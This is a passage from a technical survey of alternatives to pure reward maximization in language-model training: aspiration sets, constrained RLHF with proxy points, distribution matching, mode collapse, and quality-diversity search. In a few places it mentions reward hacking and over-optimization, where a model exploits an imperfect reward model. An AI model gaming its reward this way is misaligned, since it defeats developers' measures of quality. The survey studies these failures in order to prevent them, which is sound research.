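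Best-of-$N$ sampling, which is already used with language models, is close to quantilization. A model writes $N$ answers, and a program returns the one with the highest reward. An answer can be returned only if it is among the $N$, so this makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was originally. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound on hidden harm as a 0.1-quantilizer. The bound weakens as $N$ grows, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-$N$ is vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain.

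### Aspiration sets

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a single utility, and more is always better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) remove this ranking in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agent tracks $d$ measures, and each step adds $f(s,a,s')$ to the running totals. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{E}_0$ of acceptable expected totals, which must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable points is also acceptable. A policy fulfills this aspiration if its expected totals lie anywhere in the set.

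One of their examples is a shopper who should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of oranges and apples, for no more than one euro each. If $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and $c$ is the cost in euros, the aspiration set is

$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0,\; c \le o + a = 10\}.$$

With an aspiration set, the designer doesn't have to decide how much of one measure is worth a given amount of another. If every measure is an indicator of some event, the set can also express maximum rates for events, as in the constrained problems discussed earlier, and minimum rates for events the designer wants.

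The agent has to know which totals are still possible. The feasibility set $\mathcal{V}(s)$ contains every expected future total that some policy can achieve from state $s$, and $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ contains those that remain possible after action $a$. Starting from the end, where the only possible future total is zero, a program works backwards:

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(f(s,a,s') + \mathcal{V}(s')\big).$$

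$\mathcal{V}(s)$ then consists of all the points in the sets $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ and all mixtures of them.

Suppose there is one measure, action A can yield expected totals from 0 to 4, and action B can yield totals from 6 to 10. The target is 5. Neither action can reach it, but a mixture can:

1. The agent moves the target the shortest distance into each action's range, which gives 4 for A and 6 for B.
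2. It finds probabilities that bring the average back to the target. Here they are equal, since $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$.
3. It picks an action with those probabilities and remembers the new target, 4 or 6, for the steps that follow.

An exact target can still force extreme behavior. The highest total A can yield is 4, so the agent has to maximize the measure after choosing A and minimize it after choosing B. An interval gives the agent more room. If the designer accepts anything from 4.5 to 5.5, the agent can aim for 3 to 4 after A and 6 to 7 after B, because an equal mixture of these intervals covers exactly 4.5 to 5.5.

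The target also has to adapt to chance events. Suppose the agent chooses B, and a coin flip then puts it in a state where it can get 4 to 8 or one where it can get 8 to 12. Its interval of 6 to 7 becomes 4 to 5 in the poorer state and 8 to 9 in the richer one, which still averages 6 to 7. If a shifted interval is too wide for what is possible in the new state, the agent shrinks it. Repeating these steps guarantees that the agent fulfills the original aspiration, if that aspiration was feasible. Because the target is an average, single runs may end far from 5.

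With several measures, feasibility sets can have complicated shapes. Dima and colleagues replace them with simpler ones, such as triangles when there are two measures. Each corner gives the expected totals of one reference policy, and there is one more reference policy than there are measures. With a single measure, the reference policies are the ones that minimize and maximize it. The agent therefore has to work out how to maximize the measure, even though the method is meant to avoid maximizing.

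### Using the freedom that remains

Usually, many policies fulfill the same aspiration. If a third action C could yield anything from 2 to 8, the agent in the example could choose C every time, or start with A and compensate with B. Dima and colleagues let the agent propose any action, and then calculate the smallest amount of compensation that keeps the average on target. A designer can use this freedom to favor safer actions.

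One criterion they suggest is low variance, which keeps individual runs close to the average. Another is similarity to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. They also propose "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state, whether deliberately or through a malfunction. In an environment without chance events, it is the natural logarithm of the number of action sequences still available. A robot in a corridor with 2 possible action sequences has a potential of 0.7, and a robot in a control room with 1,000 has a potential of 6.9. An agent that favors low values would tend to stay out of the control room unless the task required it.

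Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, since optimizing an imperfect safety measure can cause the same problems as optimizing an imperfect reward. Their agent makes safer actions more likely but still chooses partly at random. Like quantilizer researchers, they argue that a randomly chosen adequate action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

The guarantee requires a finite environment with known transition probabilities, in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. Adding a clock to the state removes loops but multiplies the number of states. Nobody knows all the transition probabilities for a busy street or a conversation. Dima and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning can approximate the method when there is one measure. Their main numerical experiments test how quickly the program finds reference policies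 in random decision trees, not whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

### Proxy points in a dialogue model

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues ran the main experiment on target values for a language model in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to read a few lines of a human conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and write the next one. They used two rewards. The METEOR score measures how closely the words and phrasing of the model's line match what the person said next. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts the model's line and the person's in the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

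Moskovitz and colleagues trained models on each reward alone and tracked a separate evaluation score, their stand-in for true quality. As each reward increased, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value where the score starts to fall the proxy point. Because the two rewards influence each other, the researchers also fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards together, and took its highest point. The thresholds for the main experiment were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

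They then compared several ways to use these thresholds:

| Method | Goal of training |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of both rewards, with a limit on KL divergence |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize a weighted sum of squared distances from the two proxy points |
| All-PPO | Maximize both rewards, but keep each at or below its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
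| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, with each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The last three methods use Lagrange multipliers, which for ξ-PPO can be negative as well as positive. ξ-PPO's multiplier on intent therefore rewards the model for raising its intent score when the score is below 0.48 and penalizes it for raising the score when it is above that value.

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. Under μ-PPO the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did less well, probably because its training was unstable. The comparison was reasonably fair, since PPO and PPO-SAT used the best weights from ten preliminary runs each, as many runs as it took to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

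Changing both thresholds by 10% in either direction made ξ-PPO perform worse. With lower thresholds (about 0.21 and 0.43), the evaluation score rose faster early on but leveled off sooner. With higher thresholds (about 0.25 and 0.53), the model kept increasing the rewards past the point where they were useful. A designer therefore has to know the right targets fairly precisely.

Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of six automatic metrics as a stand-in for true quality. Three compared the model's wording with the human reply, and three measured variety and length. The researchers chose these metrics so that both rewards would eventually stop being useful, not to model human preferences directly. The experiment shows that stopping at a proxy point can work when one exists, but not that people would have preferred the resulting conversations.

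Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding a proxy point also requires some access to true quality. A developer with that access could simply stop training when quality starts to fall, but the researchers reply that no single stopping time suits several rewards, because each passes its proxy point at a different time. To save computation, they tried a version that adjusts the thresholds during a single run by periodically checking the evaluation score. It performed well and used much less computation, although the range of achievable thresholds was small enough that some of the starting guesses may already have been good.

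### Tests on larger models

A target on a proxy is useful only if the same proxy score continues to correspond to the same quality. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this on Alpaca-7B, the model that Safe RLHF started from. Their baseline was the constrained method from Moskovitz and colleagues, with a single learned reward replacing the METEOR and intent scores. The reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and they used a larger "gold" reward model based on Llama3-8B as a stand-in for true quality.

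The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing, and training was unstable. They conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when over-optimization starts. A likely reason is that the model's answers were drifting away from the kind the proxy had learned to judge. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when answers used only words that were plausible given the proxy's training data, but on only 58% for other answers, not much better than guessing. Their method directly discourages unfamiliar answers and achieved higher gold rewards than the baselines.

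Thresholds have had more success when a developer applies them without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) first checked whether a harmlessness score has a natural "good enough" level. Zephyr-7B wrote 20 answers to each test prompt, a reward model scored them from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmless. Over 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 were harmless, so pushing the score much higher would have limited benefit. But some answers above the threshold were still harmful, and the check used answers from an unmodified model that had not been optimized to exploit the score.

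SITAlign estimates how each possible next word would affect the final rewards, then favors words that raise helpfulness while keeping expected harmlessness above the threshold. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was higher by a margin of 22.3% than that of a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two rewards. SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness and satisfices only on harmlessness. It is closer to a cap than to the exact targets of ξ-PPO.

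A user may want a moderate amount of a style attribute rather than the maximum. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) let users set attributes such as formality on a scale from 1 to 7. One version put the number in the prompt, for example "formality: 2/7". The other adjusted how the model generated text, suppressing the attribute below level 4 and amplifying it above. A second language model then rated each text on the same scale. On roughly 30 of 35 dimensions, the ratings changed more with the requested level when generation was adjusted than when the number was in the prompt. A stronger response can still miss the target, as it would if requests for levels 2 and 6 produced texts rated 1 and 7.

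## Matching a target distribution of behavior

A requirement that half of a model's biographies be of women applies to the whole set of outputs, so a reader can't check it from a single biography, as they could check formality. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) calls this a distributional constraint. A requirement on every output, such as "write only about sports", is a pointwise constraint.

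Pointwise and distributional constraints can be written in the same way. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if text $x$ has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. A pointwise constraint requires the average of $\phi$ to be 1, which is possible only if every text has the feature. A distributional constraint sets the average to another value, such as 0.5. Rewarding each text separately suits pointwise constraints better than distributional ones. For example, if every biography of a woman earns a point, a model that maximizes its points will write only biographies of women.

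### The closest distribution with the required rates

Many distributions meet a 50% requirement. A model could write one biography of a woman and one of a man, and repeat them forever. To keep the original model's fluency and variety, Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution that meets the requirement while staying as close as possible to the original in KL divergence. If $a(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing $x$, and $\mu$ is the required rate, the problem is

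$$\min_p \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{a(x)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p(x)\phi(x) = \mu, \quad \sum_x p(x) = 1.$$

Give the two conditions the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\nu$, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero:

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{a(x)} + 1 - \lambda\phi(x) - \nu = 0.$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, a(x)\, e^{\lambda\phi(x)}, \qquad Z = \sum_x a(x)\, e^{\lambda\phi(x)}.$$

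This is called exponential tilting. The solution is unique because KL divergence is convex.

Suppose 10% of the original model's biographies are of women and the designer wants 50%. Tilting multiplies the weight of those biographies by $e^\lambda$ and leaves the rest alone, so

$$\frac{0.1\,e^\lambda}{0.1\,e^\lambda + 0.9} = 0.5,$$

which gives $e^\lambda = 9$ and $\lambda \approx 2.20$. Here $Z$ is 1.8, so each biography of a woman becomes 5 times as likely and every other biography 5/9 as likely. The divergence from the original is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

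The proportions within each group stay the same. A model that reached 50% women by writing about no women except athletes would be further from the original. If half of the original's biographies of women were of athletes, that model's divergence would be 0.86. Constraining one feature can still shift others. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men are artists, raising the share of women to 50% raises the share of artists from 12% to 20%. To prevent this, the designer can add a second feature for artists, with its own target and $\lambda$.

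As the required rate approaches 100%, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the solution becomes a filter. It discards every text without the feature and keeps the rest in their original proportions. A quantilizer filters its base distribution in the same way. In the example, the filter's divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

When there are several features, Khalifa and colleagues find the values of $\lambda$ numerically. They sample many texts from the original model, weight each one by $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x)}$, and adjust $\lambda$ until the weighted averages of the features are close to the targets.

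### Training a model to match it

The formula scores a finished text, but a language model writes one token at a time. One solution is to discard some finished drafts. In the example, a program could keep every biography of a woman and one in nine of the others, which takes five drafts for each biography kept. Raising a feature from 1.5% to 40% would take about 27 drafts for each text kept. Khalifa and colleagues instead train a new model $\pi$ to write texts with the target probabilities.

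Their algorithm samples texts and makes each one more likely in proportion to $a(x)e^{\lambda\phi(x)}/\pi(x)$, which is large for texts that the model writes too rarely. The samples come from an earlier copy of the model, which the algorithm replaces whenever the new version is closer to the target. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, subtract $Z$ from this weight. The average update stays the same, but there is less random noise. In the example, if the model samples from its current version and keeps the original proportions within each group, the weights are:

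| Current share of women | Weight on a biography of a woman | Weight on any other biography |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.51 | 1.2 |

The weights change sign when the model overshoots. A fixed reward would keep pushing in the same direction.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on Wikipedia biographies.

| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
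|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four rates at once | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| All scientists, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every rate moved in the right direction, but the model fell well short of the target when a feature was rare to begin with. Part of the gap may come from the step that finds $\lambda$, which stopped once the total squared error was below 0.01. That allows an error of up to 10 percentage points in a single rate before training starts.

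The method did preserve variety. In another test, the researchers wanted every text to be very positive, and compared their method with reward maximization under a KL penalty. Of 10,000 texts from the reward-trained model, 4,418 were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and 3,560 were copies of a second sentence. Across 17 pointwise experiments, reward maximization with the KL penalty satisfied the constraint slightly more often than distribution matching, but its texts were less varied and its training was less stable.

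Korbak and colleagues also found that plain reward maximization quickly satisfied the constraints but moved far from the original model and lost variety. A KL penalty only partly prevented this. Subtracting $Z$ made distribution matching more efficient. With small batches, the method with this subtraction needed about a million samples to get the word "amazing" into half of the texts, while the version without it never reached that level.

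### The target distribution in RLHF

RLHF also has a target distribution, though nobody chooses it directly. As with the constrained chatbots earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty is the original model tilted by the reward:

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, a(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Korbak and colleagues show that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) = \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, a)\Big).$$

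The expression in large brackets is the RLHF objective. Since $\log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the divergence from $p_\beta$.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets maximizing reward with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A chatbot with this policy would give everyone the same poem, which few people would want.

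In the biography example, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman and a $\beta$ of 0.455 gives the same 50% target, because $e^{1/0.455} = 9$. But if the developer switches to a model that already writes 20% of its biographies about women, the same reward and $\beta$ give a target of 69%. A developer who had specified 50% would recalculate $\lambda$, getting $e^\lambda = 4$, and the target would stay at 50%.

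Korbak describes distribution matching as strictly more general than RLHF. However, RLHF would aim for any target $p$ that gives every text some probability if the reward were $\beta\log(p(x)/a(x))$. The developer would have to choose $p$ before writing down that reward. In ordinary RLHF, the target instead depends on the raters' choices, the reward model and a $\beta$ that developers usually pick by experiment.

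### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training can minimize the divergence between the model $\pi$ and a target $p$ in either direction. RLHF minimizes reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, which is infinite if the model ever writes something that the target rules out. Khalifa and colleagues' method minimizes forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which is infinite if the model never writes something that the target includes.

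Suppose a chatbot should recommend three restaurants equally often. If it always recommends the same one, the reverse KL is only 1.10, but the forward KL is infinite. If it recommends all three equally but invents a fourth in 10% of its answers, the forward KL is only 0.11, but the reverse KL is infinite. Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking because it only mildly penalizes a model for settling on one good answer. They call forward KL mass-covering because minimizing it pushes a model to include every good answer, even if it also includes some bad ones.

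*TMPO* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the forward KL is below $\delta$, no output's probability differs from its target by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The same bound holds for reverse KL. Both divergences are zero only when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters when training stops early or the model can't represent the target.

### Why training reduces variety

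Language models often give less varied answers after training on rewards, a problem known as mode collapse. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute this to the divergence that the training minimizes. Their target for mathematical proofs is the original model with incorrect proofs filtered out, which keeps every kind of correct proof the model could already write. They argue that reward training has nearly the same target when $\beta$ is small, but loses variety because it minimizes reverse KL.

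They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Raising their method's setting $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 shifts it gradually from forward KL to reverse KL. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 attempts did. GRPO without a KL penalty greatly improved the single-attempt success rate, but the original model solved more problems once each model had about 16 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

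At $\alpha = 0.25$, the new method solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method the researchers tested, and it also beat the original model on single attempts. At $\alpha$ values of 0.995 and above, it matched the reward-based methods on single attempts and usually solved more problems over many attempts. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task. Training at low values of $\alpha$ was also unstable unless the researchers capped the largest weights.

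GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. Under the tilted distribution, the relative probability of two answers is

$$\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{a(y_1)}{a(y_2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the ratio by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. A model that matched this target perfectly would give only the top-scoring answer. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same at any $\beta$, which is why equal scores did not change the restaurant recommendations in the earlier example.

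The two explanations suit different kinds of reward. Lowering $\beta$ brings the target closer to the original model's distribution over passing answers, which can be quite varied, when the reward is pass-or-fail, but concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers when the reward is graded.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the target distribution only partly explains why a model settles on one answer. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2". In all but one run of ordinary training, it ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most runs settled on "1", which the original model preferred. Because the rewards were equal, the target always keeps "1" more common, so it can't explain the runs that settled on "2", and something in the training process must have contributed.

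Their remedy changes the target. Every answer above a quality threshold gets a reward that cancels out its original probability:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{a(z)}{a(y)},$$

where $z$ is a good answer that the original model already gives often. If a chatbot's original shares for the three restaurants were 90%, 5% and 5%, the rarer two would each get a bonus of $\beta\ln 18$, which is only 0.03 points at $\beta = 0.01$. The new target recommends each restaurant a third of the time. In the "1" or "2" task, many runs then came close to an even split. On creative questions, the better version of the method gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, and also scored higher on a separate reward model.

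*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related fix that divides the reward for an outcome by the model's current probability of producing it. Common outcomes then receive less reward, so the model produces each outcome in proportion to its original reward.

Replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with a forward one doesn't solve the problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy still takes over when its lead in reward is large compared with $\beta$. If it starts with a 50% share, leads by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.01, its final share is at least 95%, compared with over 99.99% under a reverse penalty. More variety also isn't always useful. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse penalty worked better for mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the answers too random.

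### Matching rewards in reasoning models

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply distribution matching to models that solve mathematics and coding problems. Their target is the original model multiplied by $e^{15\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the reward normalized within a group of answers. A small extra network estimates $\log Z$ for each problem, and training reduces the squared error

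$$\big(\log Z + \log\pi(y) - 15\,\hat r(y) - \log a(y)\big)^2,$$

which is zero for every answer when the model matches the target.

| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL did worse than another method on some individual benchmarks but was ahead on coding. When a second language model scored the solutions for diversity, FlowRL's score was nearly twice that of PPO, the next best.

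Matching the "full reward distribution", as Zhu and colleagues put it, may not explain these gains. If half the answers in a group are right, the normalized rewards are 1 and −1, and the target favors right answers over wrong ones by an extra factor of $e^{30}$, which nearly excludes the wrong ones. The objective also minimizes reverse KL, so by Korbak and colleagues' result it is equivalent to maximizing reward with a KL penalty of 1/15. The results also depend heavily on training details. Without a correction for using answers from a slightly older version of the model, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 26.7%, below GRPO's.

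In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that FlowRL still tends to settle on one solution because it uses reverse KL. They approximate forward KL by comparing the model's relative preferences within each group of sampled answers with a target based on the rewards. On optimization problems such as finding short routes, their method scored 43.9% on solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and accuracy in mathematics rose by 2%. The method can preserve only good solutions that appear in the sample, so it can't recover strategies the model has stopped using.

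### Matching the states an agent visits

A designer can specify the share of time a moving agent should spend in each state. Researchers call this state-marginal matching. If $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $d^*(s)$ is the target share, the agent minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^*)$.

Suppose a security robot should divide its time equally among three rooms, but currently spends 60% of it in the first, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. Training can use $\log(d^*(s)/d^\pi(s))$ as a temporary reward, where $d^*(s)$ is the target share of time in room $s$ and $d^\pi(s)$ is the current share. The rewards for the three rooms are −0.59, 0.11 and 1.20. The robot starts visiting the third room more often, which lowers the reward for being there. When the shares are equal, all three rewards are zero.

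Some targets are impossible to match. If the rooms are in a row and the robot has to alternate between the two end rooms, it must spend some time in the middle one. A target of 50%, 0% and 50% makes the reverse KL infinite as soon as the robot enters the middle room, so the designer needs to give that room a small share.

Imitation can use the same approach, with an expert's occupancy measure as the target. As in the example of the two crossings, a learner can match this measure and still miss patterns that depend on memory. Korbak and colleagues point out that their text targets avoid this limitation because they apply to complete sequences.

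Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as cases of one problem, which is to minimize some function $f$ of the occupancy measure $\rho$:

| Goal | Function to minimize |
|---|---|
| Maximize reward | $-\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)R(s,a)$ |
| Explore widely | $\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$ |
| Match a state distribution | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^*)$ |
| Imitate an expert | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{expert}})$ |

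Constrained problems also fit, with Lagrange multipliers that add a penalty when the agent exceeds a limit. In each case, training can use $-\partial f/\partial\rho(s,a)$ as the reward. This is the fixed $R(s,a)$ for an ordinary reward function, but for the other goals in the table it changes with the agent's behavior, as it did for the security robot.

Liu and colleagues also consider the case where the designer's $f$ is slightly wrong, and train the agent against the worst function within a set distance of $f$. They prove that the training converges, though in general only to a policy that small changes don't improve, which may not be the best policy overall.

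### Matching opinions, and who sets the rates

Distributional pluralism is the idea that a model's answers to a contested question should match the distribution of opinion in some population. If 60% of a town's residents want to close a street to cars, a model asked many times about the closure should support it in 60% of its answers.

RLHF can exaggerate the majority view. Suppose 60% of raters hold one opinion, 40% hold another, and each rater prefers the answer that matches their own. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the majority answer a reward that is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. If the original model was evenly divided, RLHF's target share for the majority view is 60% with $\beta = 1$ and 98% with $\beta = 0.1$.

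A distributional constraint can set the rate to 60% directly, but each question needs its own survey and target. A single rate across all questions would let errors on one question cancel out errors on another. Korbak's thesis extends distribution matching to models that respond to prompts, with a separate target distribution for each prompt.

Even a perfect match may not be what users want. Someone who asks once about the street gets one side, chosen at random, when an answer explaining both sides would be more useful. Matching opinion makes more sense for simulating a survey or writing many different characters. On factual questions, it would mean giving false answers as often as people believe them.

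The mathematics doesn't determine which rates are right. Khalifa and colleagues chose 50% for women, but they could have used the share of women on Wikipedia or in each profession. An even split seems reasonable for invented characters, whereas a summary of real people's careers should follow the facts. When the target is a population's opinions, someone has to decide whether that population is a town, a country or the model's users. Korbak takes "human preferences" to mean those of the system's designers and leaves fair targets outside the scope of the thesis.

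Kruszewski and colleagues encourage developers to publish their target distributions so that others can hold them accountable. People can easily dispute a published rate of 50%. With RLHF, a developer may never calculate the rate, and residents who object to hearing the majority view 98% of the time would have to discover that rate by asking the model repeatedly.

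## Searching a space of behaviors with quality-diversity

A target distribution is useful only if the designer knows how often each behavior should occur. Someone building a walking robot may not know how long each foot should stay on the ground, or which gait the robot will need outside the laboratory. Quality-diversity search looks for a good solution at every combination of descriptor values, so the designer can choose among them afterwards. It grew out of novelty search, which searches without regard to the goal.

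### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress toward a goal can stop a search from reaching it. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems like moving away from the goal. Similarly, a robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to a maze's exit can get stuck in a dead end beside the exit, because it would have to move away from the exit to get out. Lehman and Stanley call such objectives deceptive.

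Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes randomly altered copies of its current solutions and selects some of them to copy next. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms select the solutions with the highest scores. Novelty search selects those that behave least like the others. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the usual measure, which is the average distance between a solution's descriptor and those of its $k$ nearest neighbors:

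$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\| \mathrm{desc}(x) - \mathrm{desc}(x_i) \big\|.$$

Suppose the descriptor is the robot's final position in the maze and $k = 2$. A robot that stops 1 and 2 meters from its two nearest neighbors has a novelty of 1.5. If those distances were 6 and 8 meters, its novelty would be 7. As more robots end up in the same dead end, their novelty falls and the search moves elsewhere. The search can also store past behaviors so it doesn't keep returning to the same places.

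Novelty search is practical because many solutions behave alike. Thousands of different neural networks may drive a robot into the same wall, and the method treats them as one behavior. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, novelty search found the exit in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded getting closer to it. It also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those from a search that rewarded walking.

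A maze has walls, though, so a robot eventually runs out of new places to stop. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* notes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, where there is always another new but useless behavior to try. Novelty search also cannot prefer a good walk to a clumsy one if both are equally unusual.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search brings back a measure of quality but uses it only to compare similar solutions. *Quality Diversity* (2016) states the task as dividing the space of behaviors into niches and finding the best solution in each. Every niche counts equally, even if no solution in it can perform well. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, repeat Lehman and Stanley's analogy that making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed would not find the fastest of each.

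Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the best-known form of quality-diversity search. The designer chooses a quality measure and a few descriptors, then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. The intervals form a grid of cells, which serves as the archive. The search starts by evaluating some random solutions and putting them in their cells, then repeats five steps:

1. **Select** a solution from the archive, with every stored solution equally likely.
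2. **Vary** it by making a randomly altered copy, or by combining it with another solution.
3. **Evaluate** the copy by running it and measuring its quality and descriptors.
4. **Place** it in the cell that matches its descriptors.
5. **Keep the better** solution if the cell already has one. If the cell is empty, store the copy whatever its quality.

The search has to work this way because nobody can directly choose which cell a solution will fall into. An engineer can set the weights of a robot's neural network, but has to run the robot to learn how often its left foot touches the ground.

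Suppose a two-legged robot's gait has two descriptors, the shares of time that the left and right feet touch the ground. Each is low (below a third), middle or high (above two thirds), so the archive has nine cells. Quality is speed in centimeters per second. The archive contains three gaits: one with low left and high right contact at 10 cm/s, one with both in the middle at 30 cm/s, and one with both high at 20 cm/s. The search then tries four more gaits.

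| Left contact | Right contact | Speed | Already in the cell | Result | QD score | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 24 | Nothing | Stored | 84 | 4 of 9 |
| 45% | 60% | 27 | 30 | Discarded | 84 | 4 of 9 |
| 20% | 90% | 14 | 10 | Replaces the old gait | 88 | 4 of 9 |
| 10% | 25% | 3 | Nothing | Stored | 91 | 5 of 9 |

The second gait is faster than all but one of the gaits in the archive, but that one is in the same cell. The fourth is the slowest of all, and the search keeps it because no other gait uses both feet so little. The archive now looks like this:

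| | Right low | Right middle | Right high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left low** | 3 | – | 14 |
| **Left middle** | – | 30 | 24 |
| **Left high** | – | – | 20 |

The QD score is the sum of the qualities in the filled cells, here 3 + 14 + 30 + 24 + 20 = 91, up from 60 at the start. Quality must never be negative, or filling a cell could lower the score. The score also doesn't show whether a gain came from better solutions or more varied ones. Either speeding up the best gait from 30 to 50 cm/s or filling an empty cell with a 20 cm/s gait would raise the total to 111. Researchers therefore often also report coverage, the share of cells filled, which here is 5/9, or 56%. Mouret and Clune count only cells that some solution could fill, so if two of the nine combinations were physically impossible, coverage would be 5/7, or 71%.

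Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on both sides of an eight-pixel retina. They sorted the networks into a grid by how long their connections were and how far they divided into separate modules. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and found better solutions across it than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an earlier quality-diversity method. It also found the best single network, which was the ordinary algorithm's only goal. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary. They explained them by suggesting that a solution in one cell can be a stepping stone to a solution in another. When they traced the ancestry of four good networks, they found that it often passed through distant parts of the grid.

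### A robot that recovers from damage

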